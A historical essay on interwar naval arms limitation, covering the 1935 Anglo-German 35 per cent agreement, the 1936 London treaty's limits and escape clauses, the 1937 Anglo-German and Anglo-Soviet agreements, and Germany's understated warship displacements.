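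This freedom had one advantage for the countries that signed. If an outsider built more ships, they could build more too, whereas under a quota they might have had to let it overtake them. Hall thinks it fortunate that Britain, France and the United States did not bind themselves to fixed totals while Germany, Italy and Japan remained free. That is a good reason to prefer limits on type to a quota that only some navies accept, but such limits will not stop a race to build more ships.

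### The 35 per cent agreement

Germany asked Britain for a ratio while Britain was abandoning ratios in its talks with Japan. Hitler had mentioned a German fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's to the British ambassador in November 1934, and he repeated the figure in a speech on 21 May 1935. His envoy, Joachim von Ribbentrop, demanded when talks opened in London on 4 June that Britain accept it before he would discuss anything else. Craigie and the Admiralty had hoped to discuss building programmes, but they gave way. The Cabinet agreed the next day, and Britain told the Germans on 6 June that it accepted.

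The terms are in *Exchange of notes between the United Kingdom and Germany* (1935), dated 18 June:

- The German fleet would stand to the combined fleets of the British Commonwealth in the proportion of 35 to 100, permanently.
- In principle the same percentage would apply to each category of ship. Any excess in one category would mean a reduction in another.
- Germany could have 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage. It could go up to 100 per cent after giving notice and holding a "friendly discussion", provided its whole fleet stayed within 35 per cent.
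- Germany would keep to the ratio whatever other powers built, though in exceptional circumstances it could invite Britain to re-examine the situation.

This was the only tonnage quota that a navy outside the Washington treaty accepted from one of its signatories, and it was very generous. The Versailles limit had been 108,000 tons, and 35 per cent of the British fleet was about 400,000. Germany's battleship quota, at 35 per cent of Britain's Washington ceiling, was 183,750 tons, slightly more than France or Italy had received in 1922. The total would also rise whenever Britain built more ships. Britain had hoped to keep Germany below 178,000 tons until 1942.

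The German government later explained the offer as a gesture of friendship. World War II Database's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939) quotes Germany's statement that it had acted in the "firm conviction" that another war with Britain was impossible. Germany wrote this while denouncing the agreement, so it had an interest in making the original offer look sincere. Hitler may well have hoped to keep Britain neutral, but he also had more immediate reasons. The agreement gave him British consent to break the naval clauses of Versailles only two months after Britain, France and Italy had jointly condemned German rearmament at Stresa.

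The limit also constrained Germany little in the short term. Craigie and Eyres-Monsell doubted that Germany could reach 35 per cent before 1942, and Ribbentrop presented completion by 1942 as the slowest programme his government would consider. Like the South American quotas reported from Rome, the limit was well above the country's existing fleet. For Japan, a ratio of 60 per cent of the American fleet was a permanent mark of inferiority. Germany may have minded a ratio less than Japan did because it was starting from a lower position, and 35 per cent of the British fleet raised its standing.

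On the British side, Eyres-Monsell argued that Germany was already building and that only war could stop it. He told the Commons that Germany would have accepted an army of 300,000 men in January 1934 and now had 550,000. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1935) likewise argued that each time other powers refused a German offer, the next one was higher. Admiral Chatfield, the professional head of the navy, reasoned that Japan's fleet was 64 per cent of Britain's, so a German fleet of 35 per cent would leave Britain just able to face both. This calculation left a margin of one per cent and assumed that Japan would stay at 64 per cent, which it had refused to promise.

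The Labour MP who opened the July debate called the agreement "rearmament with a vengeance" and complained that it set no limit on the size of individual ships. Another Labour member, Seymour Cocks, objected that nobody would supervise it. Both were right about these omissions, and Eyres-Monsell hoped to settle the question of ship size at a general conference.

### How France, Italy and the Soviet Union reacted

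France had helped write the Versailles treaty and had not agreed to change it. Soon after the announcement, the naval commission of its Chamber of Deputies resolved unanimously that France had regained complete freedom to build. The commission argued that France had accepted the Washington limits only because Versailles limited Germany. For about the next six months, the French government refused to negotiate on naval matters.

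French and British politicians also disagreed about what 35 per cent meant. Eyres-Monsell compared whole fleets. France had half of Britain's tonnage, which put it more than 40 per cent above the German quota, whereas before 1914 its fleet had been 30 per cent weaker than Germany's. Cocks compared modern battleships. Germany could build 166,000 tons of them (35 per cent of Britain's actual battleship tonnage), while France had only 154,000 tons built, under construction or planned. The New Republic's *Britain Veers Toward Germany* noted that France also had two coasts to defend and Germany one. Cocks's comparison was more useful to a French admiral, because much of the tonnage Eyres-Monsell counted was old.

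Italy reacted less sharply. Reports in July suggested that it might expand its fleet too, and in a September note to Britain it took the same position as France on programme declarations. Its naval policy depended mainly on the size of the French fleet, so an increase in French building mattered more to Italy than the German quota did.

The agreement was unpopular around the Baltic. According to the Labour MP Cocks, politicians in Moscow denounced it because it gave Germany command of that sea. Cocks himself opposed the agreement, but the complaint is plausible because the Soviet Union had only two old battleships left in the Baltic and Britain had just approved a far larger German fleet. He also read out a report quoting a Swedish newspaper, which said that every new German ship worsened Sweden's position and that the German and Russian fleets had roughly balanced each other before 1914.

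The agreement therefore made it harder to persuade other countries to accept quotas. In mid-July Craigie conceded that there was little hope of agreement on building programmes and suggested concentrating on ship types. The government announced this approach on 22 July. It still had no agreement on ship types with Germany, whose plans already included a 35,000-ton battleship.

### The ceilings of 1936

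The five Washington powers met in London on 9 December 1935. Japan again demanded a common upper limit and withdrew on 15 January. Italy helped draft the treaty but refused to sign while it was under League sanctions for invading Abyssinia. The United States, France and most of the British Commonwealth signed on 25 March 1936.

The treaty, which NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces, was to last until the end of 1942. It contained no quotas. These were its limits for new ships:

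| Class | Ships it covered | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital ships | Above 10,000 tons, or above 8,000 tons with guns over 8 inches | 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns; until 1943, none below 17,500 tons or with main guns under 10 inches |
| Small capital ships | Up to 8,000 tons, with guns over 8 inches | 14-inch guns; until 1943, no main guns under 10 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | All sizes | 23,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns, with at most ten guns over 5.25 inches |
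| Heavy cruisers | Up to 10,000 tons, with guns over 6.1 and up to 8 inches | None until 1943 |
| Light cruisers | 3,000 to 10,000 tons, with guns up to 6.1 inches | 8,000 tons until 1943 |
| Destroyers and similar ships | 100 to 3,000 tons, with guns up to 6.1 inches | No further limit |
| Submarines | All sizes | 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns |

Until 1943 the parties could not start building any surface warship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, apart from carriers and auxiliaries. This gap was meant to stop navies from evading the cruiser limits by building small battleships like Germany's three armoured ships. The separate class for small capital ships suited the smaller navies because it allowed coast-defence ships like Sweden's.

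The limit on battleship size had not changed since 1922. Britain wanted smaller ships, but the United States would not agree. *The Spectator* later complained in *Why Battleships?* (1936) that Italy, Germany and Japan had all offered at some point to accept much lower limits. The main concession on battleships was a conditional reduction in the limit on gun size.

The treaty kept the Washington bans on building oversized ships for foreign customers and on transferring warships to foreign navies. A party that accepted a foreign order now had to tell the others about the ship's guns, which the 1922 rules had not required. But the treaty dropped the promise not to seize a customer's unfinished ships in wartime.

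### The notification timetable

In 1922 the signatories had promised to report foreign orders after signing the contract. The 1936 treaty required them to announce their own ships before starting them. The procedure covered every class in the table:

1. In the first four months of each year, a party sent the others its annual programme. This gave the number of ships in each class and the calibre of each ship's largest gun.
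2. At least four months before laying a keel, it sent the ship's particulars, including its displacement, dimensions, speed, machinery, guns and torpedo tubes.
3. It could not lay the keel until four months after both the programme and the particulars had reached every other party.
4. If it made an important change to the design before then, it had to report the change and wait another four months.
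5. It reported the date of the keel-laying as soon as possible, and the completed ship's particulars within a month of completion.
6. Each January it reported important alterations to its ships, and any that it had scrapped.

The treaty defined a month as thirty days. If Britain sent its programme on 1 March and a cruiser's particulars on 1 June, it could lay the keel at the end of September. If it then enlarged the guns and reported the change on 1 September, it had to wait until the end of December.

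The information stayed confidential until the government that supplied it chose to publish it. A party could not start a ship it had left out of its programme. It could ask to change the programme during the year if new circumstances threatened its security, but another party's building within the limits did not count as one. So if France announced six battleships, Britain could match them, but normally only in the following year's programme.

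Britain had first proposed six-year programmes but accepted annual notice, partly because it doubted that Germany, or later Japan, would agree to more. The new treaty required four months' warning, less than the six months that Greece and Turkey had promised each other, but it required far more detail. It provided for no inspections, so a party that lied about a ship's displacement might escape discovery for years.

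### Who could join

Unlike the Washington treaty, the 1936 treaty had an accession clause. Article 31 let a country join at any time, but only if the 1930 London treaty had been signed on its behalf. Japan, Italy, the Irish Free State and South Africa could therefore join, but Germany, the Soviet Union and every smaller navy could not.

The limits of 1936 were the same for everyone, so Sweden or Germany could have accepted them without first negotiating a quota, but there was a political obstacle. Britain had wanted Germany and the Soviet Union to join the conference once agreement was in sight, but France would not meet Germany on terms that implied it accepted German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. Britain then suggested sending a draft to all the naval powers before anyone signed. The Americans refused because they wanted a signed treaty before their delegation went home.

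Britain's remaining option was to offer non-signatories separate treaties on the same terms, beginning with Germany. When someone pointed out that this would displease the Soviet Union, the British decided to offer it a treaty too.

### How one ship could release everyone

The Washington treaty had given its signatories no right to respond to an outsider's building in peacetime. Article 25 of the new treaty, its main escape clause, gave them one. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a capital ship, carrier or submarine that broke the limits, any party could notify the others that it intended to exceed them, and explain how far and why. The parties would then consult and try to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notification, unless they had agreed otherwise, every party could depart from the limits while the treaty remained in force.

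Suppose the Soviet Union, still outside the treaty, authorised one battleship of 40,000 tons for the Baltic. On 1 March France gives notice that it will build one of the same size. The parties consult but fail to agree. By the end of May, France, Britain and the United States are all free to build battleships above 35,000 tons, although a Soviet ship in the Baltic is no danger to the United States. They are also free to exceed the limits on carriers, cruisers and submarines, although the Soviet Union has not exceeded those. Germany, also outside the treaty, has been free to respond from the start.

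An outsider could trigger the clause by authorising a ship, even before building it. Read literally, the clause covered any outsider's capital ship that fell within the forbidden gap, so a fourth German armoured ship of 10,000 tons with 11-inch guns would have been enough. However, an outsider could build twenty battleships of 35,000 tons without triggering it.

Cruisers had a separate, looser escape clause. A party could resume building cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns if it thought that the number of cruisers another country was building, whether or not that country was a party, materially affected its security. All the other parties could then do the same.

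The limit on battleship guns was weaker still, because it could be lifted without an oversized ship, consultation or a waiting period. If any Washington signatory had not agreed to 14-inch guns by the time the treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the limit would rise to 16 inches for everyone. Japan refused on 27 March 1937, according to a list in Cultural Japan of exhibits from the Tokyo war crimes trial. The United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain kept 14-inch guns in the ships it had already designed, because a change would have caused a long delay.

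Germany and the Soviet Union had no such veto over the gun limit, because neither had signed at Washington, but either could trigger Article 25. So could Japan, and in 1938 the parties did use the clause because of Japanese battleships. Britain could not remove that risk, but it could reduce the number of countries that might trigger the clause. To illustrate with invented figures, if Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union each had a one-in-five chance of building an oversized ship, and decided independently, the limits would have had about a 51 per cent chance of surviving. With only Japan outside, the chance would have been 80 per cent. In reality the decisions were not independent, since a large German ship would have made a large Soviet one more likely, and this was a reason to bring in both countries together.

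The Admiralty thought it too dangerous to accept the limits if both Germany and Japan stayed out. On 18 March 1936, a week before the signing, the Cabinet decided not to ratify the treaty until Britain had an agreement with Germany. The treaty could not come into force until every signatory had ratified it. Germany had accepted the limits in principle in February, on condition that the Soviet Union accepted them without reservations.

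## The 1937 agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union

Britain approached Germany as soon as the London treaty was signed in March 1936, and held separate talks with the Soviet Union. The negotiations took nearly sixteen months. On 17 July 1937 Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, and Duff Cooper, the new First Lord of the Admiralty, signed an agreement with each country at the Foreign Office. Joachim von Ribbentrop, by then ambassador in London, signed for Germany, and the ambassador Ivan Maisky led the Soviet side.

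The League of Nations (1938) printed both agreements in its Treaty Series. Each has thirty articles, most of them copied almost word for word from the 1936 treaty. The rest record what the Soviet Union demanded before it would sign and what Germany then asked for in return.

### Two treaties instead of one

Neither country met the 1936 treaty's condition for accession, and France would hardly have agreed to change it in Germany's favour. France and the United States would also have had to sign each exception for the Soviet Union in a general treaty. Duff Cooper told the Commons on 20 July that "the other Powers" thought the main Soviet exception fair (Hansard, 1937). Britain had evidently consulted them, but they did not have to sign the bilateral treaties.

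The drawback of this arrangement was that it linked Germany and the Soviet Union to the other treaty powers only through Britain. The parties to the 1936 treaty all informed one another of their building plans, but Germany and the Soviet Union each sent theirs to Britain alone, which had to keep them confidential. Britain could pass on two kinds of notice in confidence to its other treaty partners: a decision to build heavy cruisers (those with guns above 6.1 inches), and a Soviet decision to exceed the limits in the Far East. Since the drafters specifically authorised these two, Britain presumably had no right to pass on the rest.

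If that reading is correct, France gained no treaty right to learn what Germany was building, and Germany, which had made its signature depend on a Soviet one, gained no right to see the Soviet programme. Germany and the Soviet Union would have owed each other nothing under the agreements. If either broke its agreement, only Britain could have complained of a breach.

### Why Germany waited for the Soviet Union

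Earl Stanhope explained the German condition when he presented the agreements to the House of Lords on 26 July (Hansard, 1937). Germany had been willing to sign if "the other great Baltic Power" accepted similar obligations. Stanhope thought this legitimate and said Britain would have done the same.

The condition is slightly puzzling, because the escape clause would have let Germany answer an oversized Soviet ship anyway. But with a three-month wait, Germany would have started its own ship well after the Soviet one. It would also have been reporting its plans to a foreign government while the Soviet Union had no such obligation. A less respectable motive may have been that, if Moscow refused, Germany could stay free of the limits and blame the Soviet Union.

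The Soviet government had its own reasons to sign in July 1937. It obtained a text almost identical to Germany's, and it gave up little because it had not yet laid down a new battleship.

Article 30 of each agreement made the German condition legally binding. The two agreements had to take effect at the same moment, and neither could do so until the 1936 treaty was in force. Britain had not yet ratified that treaty, and Eden confirmed on 30 June 1937 that it was waiting for the German and Soviet talks (Hansard, 1937). The United States had ratified in May 1936, and France did so on 24 June 1937. So for more than a year a Soviet refusal could have left Britain, France and the United States without any naval treaty among themselves.

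The Soviet negotiators had considerable leverage and used it. In February 1936 Germany had wanted the Soviet Union to accept the limits without reservations, but by July 1937 it had settled for "similar obligations" with several reservations.

### The terms compared

The table sets the two agreements against the 1936 treaty, whose text NavWeaps reproduces. Tonnages are standard displacement.

| Subject | 1936 treaty | Anglo-German agreement | Anglo-Soviet agreement |
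| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battleship size | 35,000 tons | 35,000 tons | 35,000 tons, with a Far Eastern exception |
| Battleship guns | 14 inches, or 16 if a Washington power refused | 16 inches | 16 inches, with the same exception |
| Aircraft carriers | 23,000 tons | 23,000 tons | 23,000 tons, with the same exception |
| Submarines | 2,000 tons | 2,000 tons | 2,000 tons, with the same exception |
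| Light cruisers | 8,000 tons until 1943 | 8,000 tons until 1943 | 8,000 tons until 1943, with the same exception |
| Heavy cruisers | None until 1943, unless a party judged that another country's cruisers affected its security | None "in principle" until 1943, but allowed on notice; Britain acknowledged a right to five | None "in principle" until 1943, but allowed on notice; Britain expected up to seven |
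| Building plans | To all parties, four months before the keel | To Britain, four months before the keel | To Britain, four months before the keel, except for some Far Eastern ships |
| Total tonnage | No limit | 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's, under the 1935 agreement | No limit |
| Duration | To the end of 1942 | To the end of 1942 | To the end of 1942 |

The Manawatu Standard's *Naval Agreements* (1937) explained that the negotiators left out the article on 14-inch guns because Japan's refusal to accept that limit had made the article pointless.

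The 1937 agreements were looser on heavy cruisers than the treaty they copied. Either government could resume building them by notifying the other, without giving a reason or waiting the usual four months. The other government could then build heavy cruisers too.

Neither agreement let a government withdraw before the end of 1942, but each copied the escape clauses of the 1936 treaty. A. V. Alexander, a former Labour minister for the navy, told the Commons that the treaty was "mostly paper". He thought Article 26, the clause on new circumstances, was broad enough to release anybody.

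Alexander's criticism of Article 26 was too harsh. The article allowed a government to depart from its declared programme for one year, after giving notice and waiting three months, but it did not allow a larger ship. Duff Cooper had just described the article as loosely as Alexander did, and MPs had received the two agreements only late the night before, as one of them complained in the same debate in Hansard. Alexander's criticism about money was stronger. By his figures, British naval spending had averaged about £55 million a year from 1923 to 1934 and stood at £105 million in 1937, and nothing in the 1936 treaty or the new agreements would reduce it.

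Britain also had to trust what the other two governments reported, because neither agreement gave anyone the power to enter German or Soviet shipyards. The bill before Parliament gave the Admiralty power to enter shipyards and collect particulars of warships under construction, but only in Britain.

### Soviet ships in the Far East

In a report carried in the Evening Star's *Naval Agreements* (1937), the London correspondent of the New York Times described the Soviet demand to exempt its Far Eastern warships as one of the greatest difficulties in the talks. The Soviet Union faced Japan across a narrow sea, and Japan had accepted no limits and told nobody what it was building. Without the exemption, the Soviet Union would have had to accept limits and disclose its plans while its most likely naval enemy did neither.

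The exemption covered both information and size, and was to last until the Soviet Union and Japan reached their own agreement.

Under the part on information, the duty to report a ship depended on where it came from and where it was going:

| Origin of the ship | Where it would serve | What the Soviet Union had to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built in the Soviet Far East | Far East | Nothing |
| Built in the Soviet Far East | Elsewhere | Full particulars |
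| Built in the Soviet Far East | Far East at first, then the Baltic or Black Sea | Full particulars, which had to reach Britain before the ship left |
| Built in European Russia | Anywhere | Full particulars |
| Bought | Anywhere | Full particulars |

Vice-Admiral Taylor, the Conservative MP, asked whether the Soviet Union could send ships from Europe to the Far East. Duff Cooper replied, in effect, that it could, but that Britain would have full information about them. This made the exemption much narrower than it sounded, because the large Soviet yards in 1937 were at Leningrad and on the Black Sea, and Britain would hear about any battleship meant for the Pacific well before it sailed.

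The Soviet navy had been sending submarines to Vladivostok by rail, in sections, and assembling them there. The agreement does not settle whether these boats counted as built in Europe or in the Far East, so a Soviet official could reasonably have argued for keeping them off the list.

The arrangement left Britain with incomplete information about navies in the Far East, where it had large interests and few ships, and left Germany in some doubt about how many ships might one day appear in the Baltic. The rule that a ship could not leave the Far East before Britain had its particulars gave Germany only limited reassurance, because the particulars could be telegraphed in a few hours and Britain would not necessarily have been free to share them. Distance protected Germany better, since a fleet needed months to make the voyage.

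### Freedom to follow Japan above the limits

Article 2 contains the part of the exemption that covers size. It frees the Soviet Far Eastern fleet from all the limits, but the Soviet Union promises not to exceed them unless Japan, or "any other Power in the Far East", does so first.

If Japan built a ship over the treaty limits, the Soviet Union could exceed them too, provided it notified Britain before laying the keel. It did not have to follow Article 25, the ordinary escape clause, which required an explanation, consultation and a three-month wait. The agreement did not limit the Soviet ship to the size of the Japanese one, so a Japanese battleship of 36,000 tons could have justified a Soviet battleship of 60,000.

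The rules on advance notification still limited how soon the Soviet Union could start an oversized battleship, though this may have been accidental. For ships built in European Russia, they required four months between giving a ship's particulars and laying its keel. Read literally, they would have imposed a longer wait on an oversized battleship built at Leningrad than Article 25 would have required. Only in the Far East could the Soviet Union start one at once, and no yard there was ready to build a battleship.

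The phrase about other powers in the Far East is also somewhat unclear, because Britain and the United States both had possessions and warships there. If either had used its own escape clause to build a larger battleship and sent it to Singapore or Manila, the Soviet Union could have claimed the right to respond.

Germany worried that a ship built to fight Japan would end up in the Baltic. Article 2 addressed this by barring the Soviet Union from using an oversized ship anywhere but the Far East, wherever it had built the ship, and from transferring one from there to the Baltic or Black Sea fleets. This was close to a separate ceiling for each sea, which would have suited the Soviet argument at Rome in 1924.

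The compromise was reasonable for peacetime but would have been worth very little in a war, because Article 24 allowed a government at war to suspend any of its obligations. If the Soviet Union and Germany had gone to war, the Soviet government could have suspended its promise to keep large ships out of the Baltic just when Germany needed it. A battleship built at Leningrad for the Pacific might also still have been in the Baltic, complete or nearly so, when war broke out.

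### Seven cruisers and a 7.1-inch gun

The Soviet navy had already chosen a 7.1-inch gun for its new 8,000-ton cruisers, which put them among the heavy cruisers that the 1936 treaty banned.

Duff Cooper explained the concession to the Commons by saying that the Soviet Union lacked the plant to make 6-inch guns and could not now switch over. Stanhope said much the same to the Lords. But *Naval Treaties*, a newspaper report of the signing, attributed the concession to "the Japanese cruiser development". The two explanations are compatible. Japan's large cruisers would account for the original choice of a heavier gun, and the state of Soviet factories would explain the refusal to change it. Ministers had a reason to stress the factories, since any navy could claim to be worried about another country's cruisers.

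The figure of seven ships comes from the ministers' speeches and from a note that Eden sent to Ribbentrop on the day of the signing, not from the Anglo-Soviet agreement itself. Duff Cooper described seven as the maximum contemplated and hoped the Soviet Union would not need them all. Under the articles, the Soviet Union could have notified Britain of an eighth and built it, and Britain's only recourse would have been to build heavy cruisers itself.

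Lord Strabolgi, a Labour peer who had worked on warship design, doubted that a 16-inch gun was much better than a 14-inch one, but he saw a tremendous gain in moving from 6 inches to 8. A navy that had kept to the treaty and built cruisers with 6-inch guns would have been at a disadvantage against the Soviet ships. Germany had more to fear from them than Britain did, because some of them would be based in the Baltic, and it was Germany that asked for compensation.

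### What Germany obtained

The 1935 agreement entitled Germany to five cruisers with 8-inch guns, since the British Commonwealth had fifteen and 35 per cent of that is a little over five. Eden disclosed in his note that during the 1935 talks Germany had privately promised to stop at three, provided no other power laid down more ships of this type. Britain then told Germany about the seven Soviet cruisers. Germany replied that its promise no longer held, and Britain agreed.

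Because of the Soviet exception, Germany recovered the right to build two 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, each larger and more heavily armed than the Soviet ships the exception allowed. Germany said it would not use this right unless "special circumstances" compelled it to, but it would decide for itself what those were. Duff Cooper told the Commons that, as far as the government knew, Germany did not intend to lay down the two ships.

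His answer left out that the note also allowed Germany to acquire the two ships by converting cruisers with smaller guns. In December 1936 Germany had laid down the *Seydlitz*, officially a 6-inch-gun cruiser but big enough for 8-inch guns. It laid down a second, the *Lützow*, on 2 August 1937, sixteen days after signing. Germany could therefore have its fourth and fifth heavy cruisers without laying down another ship.

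Germany's other gains are in a declaration, attached to the agreement, that settled how the 35 per cent ratio would work. Because the tonnage quota might not equal a whole number of ships, the declaration allowed Germany to exceed the ratio for up to ten years to complete a ship, as long as the excess was no more than 17,500 tons, half the maximum size of a battleship. For battleships, this amounted to rounding to the nearest ship. A quota of 183,750 tons, for example, would have given Germany room for five 35,000-ton battleships, with 8,750 tons left over. A sixth would have exceeded the quota by 26,250 tons, more than the declaration allowed. If British building had raised the quota to 192,500 tons, the excess would have been exactly 17,500 tons, and Germany could have built the sixth ship after discussing it with Britain.

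Britain also obtained what Stanhope called the "most valuable concession" when Germany agreed in principle to keep the same proportion of over-age cruisers and destroyers as Britain did. A ship was over-age once it had passed the age at which a treaty allowed its replacement. Every navy kept some over-age ships, but Germany was building almost a whole fleet from scratch and could have filled its quota with new ones. As an invented example, suppose the Commonwealth had 400,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, 100,000 of them over-age. Germany's 35 per cent quota would be 140,000 tons. If all of it were modern, Germany would have 47 per cent of the Commonwealth's modern tonnage. Keeping the same proportion of old ships would reduce Germany's modern tonnage to 105,000, or 35 per cent of the Commonwealth's.

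Stanhope overstated the concession, which covered only cruisers, destroyers and similar ships. Germany could also depart from it in special circumstances, such as heavier building by other European powers. Germany had hardly any old ships, so the declaration treated several classes built under the Versailles limits as over-age early. Cruisers such as the *Emden* would count as over-age after fifteen years instead of twenty. Even so, of the German cruisers built since the war, only the *Emden*, completed in 1925, would have reached fifteen before the agreement expired.

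| Exception | Problem it answered | Cost to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreported Soviet ships in the Far East | Japan reported nothing | Britain could not follow part of the Soviet fleet |
| Soviet freedom to exceed the limits in the Far East | Japan was free to build any size of ship | Germany had to rely on a promise to keep such ships out of the Baltic |
| Soviet cruisers with 7.1-inch guns | The Soviet Union could not readily make 6-inch guns | The pause in building heavy cruisers was no longer complete |
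| Two more German heavy cruisers | The seven Soviet cruisers | Britain and France faced a possible five instead of three |

### If Japan built an oversized battleship

In the Lords debate, Earl Howe asked what would happen if Japan turned out to have built a fast battleship of more than 35,000 tons with 16-inch or 18-inch guns. The answer is complicated and has to be worked out from the 1936 treaty and the two 1937 agreements together.

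Article 25 of each agreement applied when "a Power not a party to the present Agreement" exceeded the limits. Only Britain and Germany were parties to the Anglo-German agreement, so the Soviet Union was an outsider to it, just as Japan was. A Soviet ship could therefore release Germany from the limits even if the Anglo-Soviet agreement permitted that ship. In the same way, a German ship could release the Soviet Union.

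Suppose Japan authorises a 45,000-ton battleship on 1 January and this becomes known. The dates below use the agreements' thirty-day months.

| Date | Event | Why the rules allow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January | Japan authorises the ship | Japan has signed nothing |
| 15 January | The Soviet Union notifies Britain that it will build a large battleship for the Pacific | Its Far Eastern exception requires only notice |
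| 1 February | Germany notifies Britain that it will build a ship of 45,000 tons | Japan and the Soviet Union are both outside the Anglo-German agreement |
| 2 May | Germany and Britain may exceed the limits as far as each other is concerned | Three months have passed since Germany's notice |
| 2 May | The Soviet Union notifies Britain that it will build a second large ship, for the Baltic | Germany is outside the Anglo-Soviet agreement |
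| 31 July | The Soviet Union may exceed the limits in Europe, and Britain may do so as far as the Soviet Union is concerned | Three months have passed since the Soviet notice |

Seven months after a Japanese decision, the limit on battleship size no longer applied in either the Pacific or the Baltic, although every government had kept its agreements. A Japanese battleship posed no danger to Germany, but Germany alone judged what its security required.

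Britain's position is the most awkward because it is a party to all three treaties, and release from one does not free it from the others. In this example, Germany's notice releases Britain from its obligations to Germany on 2 May. If Britain waits until 1 April to notify France and the United States under the 1936 treaty, it remains bound to them until 30 June, while Germany may already be building.

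Britain could avoid that delay by giving notice under all three treaties as soon as it heard about the Japanese ship. But three months after a notice under Article 25, both parties to the agreement were free to depart from its limits, so a notice that let Britain match Japan in the Pacific would also let Germany build larger ships for the North Sea. Britain could use the three months of consultation to seek agreement on smaller departures or none. Germany would presumably have wanted something in return, as it had over the two cruisers.

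Some restraints would have survived. Governments that exceeded the limits still had to report a ship's particulars before laying the keel, except for the Soviet ships already exempt. Germany also remained bound by the 35 per cent ratio, a kind of limit no other party had. Its quota had room for five battleships of 35,000 tons or four of 45,000, so larger ships would have meant fewer ships.

The escape clause in the 1937 agreements was wider than Article 25 of the 1936 treaty, which a non-signatory's cruisers could not trigger. The 1937 versions also covered breaches of the ban on heavy cruisers. The seven Soviet cruisers broke that ban, and the Soviet Union was not a party to the Anglo-German agreement. Read literally, the clause allowed Germany to cite those cruisers as grounds for building a bigger battleship from the day the agreement came into force. Eden's note suggests that both governments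 had settled the cruiser question more narrowly, but it did not rule out the literal reading.

Lord Strabolgi told the House of Lords that as long as Japan and Italy stayed out there was "no limitation at all". That was an exaggeration, since no country was then known to have exceeded 35,000 tons. Duff Cooper said the government was fairly satisfied that Japan was making 16-inch guns, and that the government had no information about anything larger. He did not think Japan would wilfully start such a ruinous competition.

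### Ratification and the agreements that followed

The Manawatu Standard had expected all three treaties to be in force by 31 July 1937. The 1936 treaty came into force on 29 July. The two agreements took effect on 4 November, when the governments exchanged ratifications, as Press' *Naval Agreement Ratified* (1937) reported. The Soviet agreement took effect in English only. Maisky sent Eden the Russian text on 12 November, and Eden accepted it a week later.

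Also on 4 November, Japan laid the keel of the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, at the Kure naval yard. The secret held at first, but by the following summer suspicion of Japan had led the parties to the 1936 treaty to use their escape clause. Britain then had to amend the bilateral agreements one at a time. The amendment with Germany took effect on 30 June 1938 (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Anglo-German Agreement of 17 July 1937*, 1938), and the Soviet one followed on 6 July (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Anglo-Soviet Agreement of 17 July 1937*, 1938).

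In July 1937, Stanhope hoped that every country with warships would eventually join the system. He listed talks with Poland and Turkey, a planned joint treaty with Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland, and early discussions with Greece and Yugoslavia. At least five of these eight countries signed, Poland on 27 April 1938 and the four Nordic states on 21 December. Maiolo's *Naval Armaments Diplomacy in Northern Waters* examines the origins of the Nordic agreement. Italy acceded to the 1936 treaty on 2 December 1938, after coming to terms with Britain over Abyssinia.

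In the 1920s Poland, Denmark and Norway had all wanted larger quotas than their existing fleets would have given them. In 1938 nobody asked them to propose a quota. The 35,000-ton limit did not constrain them, since none of them was likely to build a ship half that size. By the end of that year Japan was the only major naval power with no obligation to limit its ships or report them.

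## Whether the 1937 agreements were kept

In 1937 Germany and the Soviet Union promised Britain that they would keep their new ships within the limits and report truthfully what they were building, but both countries broke both promises. The evidence is more mixed, at least for Germany, on whether the agreements changed any country's plans. This is a separate question because a country can keep its promises and still build exactly what it would have built anyway.

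### German ships and their declared weights

The table compares the standard displacement that Germany declared for its largest new ships with modern estimates.

| Ships | Laid down | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons, approximate) | Excess over declared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* | 1935 | 26,000 each | 32,000 each | 23 per cent |
| *Bismarck* | July 1936 | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17 per cent |
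| *Tirpitz* | Autumn 1936 | 35,000 | 42,000 | 20 per cent |
| Five heavy cruisers of the *Admiral Hipper* class | 1935–1937 | 10,000 each | 14,000 each | 40 per cent |

Germany lied about the size of the *Scharnhorst* and its sister, even though both were within the 35,000-ton limit. The *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* exceeded it. The cruisers exceeded their own limit by the largest proportion. At 14,000 tons, they were in the prohibited range between cruisers and battleships.

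Germany designed all these ships before it signed the 1937 agreement. Its constructors settled the main features of the *Bismarck* between 1934 and 1936, and both battleships were on the slipway when Ribbentrop came to the Foreign Office in July 1937. Germany therefore accepted a 35,000-ton limit while building two ships that it knew were larger, rather than exceeding the limit later as a design grew.

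Erich Raeder, the former head of the German navy, described the habit of late disclosure at his Nuremberg trial. In testimony reproduced by the Battleship Bismarck Website, he said that Hitler had at first approved only 18,000 to 19,000 tons for an earlier design (identifiable from its turrets as the *Scharnhorst*), although the navy knew that a third 28-centimetre turret would bring it to 25,000 or 26,000. Raeder saw no reason to announce the larger figure, because navies customarily revealed new types of ship as late as possible. Most navies did follow this custom, but advance notification was supposed to end it.

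Some overrun was normal. *Stalin's Big-Fleet Program* (Hauner, 2004) gives 38,000 tons for Britain's new battleships and 38,500 for France's, which would put them 9 and 10 per cent over the limit. Designers add armour and anti-aircraft guns during construction, and ships often come out heavier than planned. An excess of 6,000 or 7,000 tons is too large to explain this way.

### What the British believed

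The Admiralty accepted Germany's figure of 35,000 tons for the *Bismarck*. The declared draught was shallow for such a long, broad ship, and British naval planners took this as a sign that Germany had the Baltic's shallow approaches in mind. The simpler explanation was that the ship was heavier than declared and would sit deeper in the water.

Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, calls this a masterly deception and says the British helped by refusing to believe that the two ships were meant for the open ocean. It also says Raeder ordered a 45,000-ton ship. That figure is too high for standard displacement, although the *Bismarck* weighed more than that with its fuel on board.

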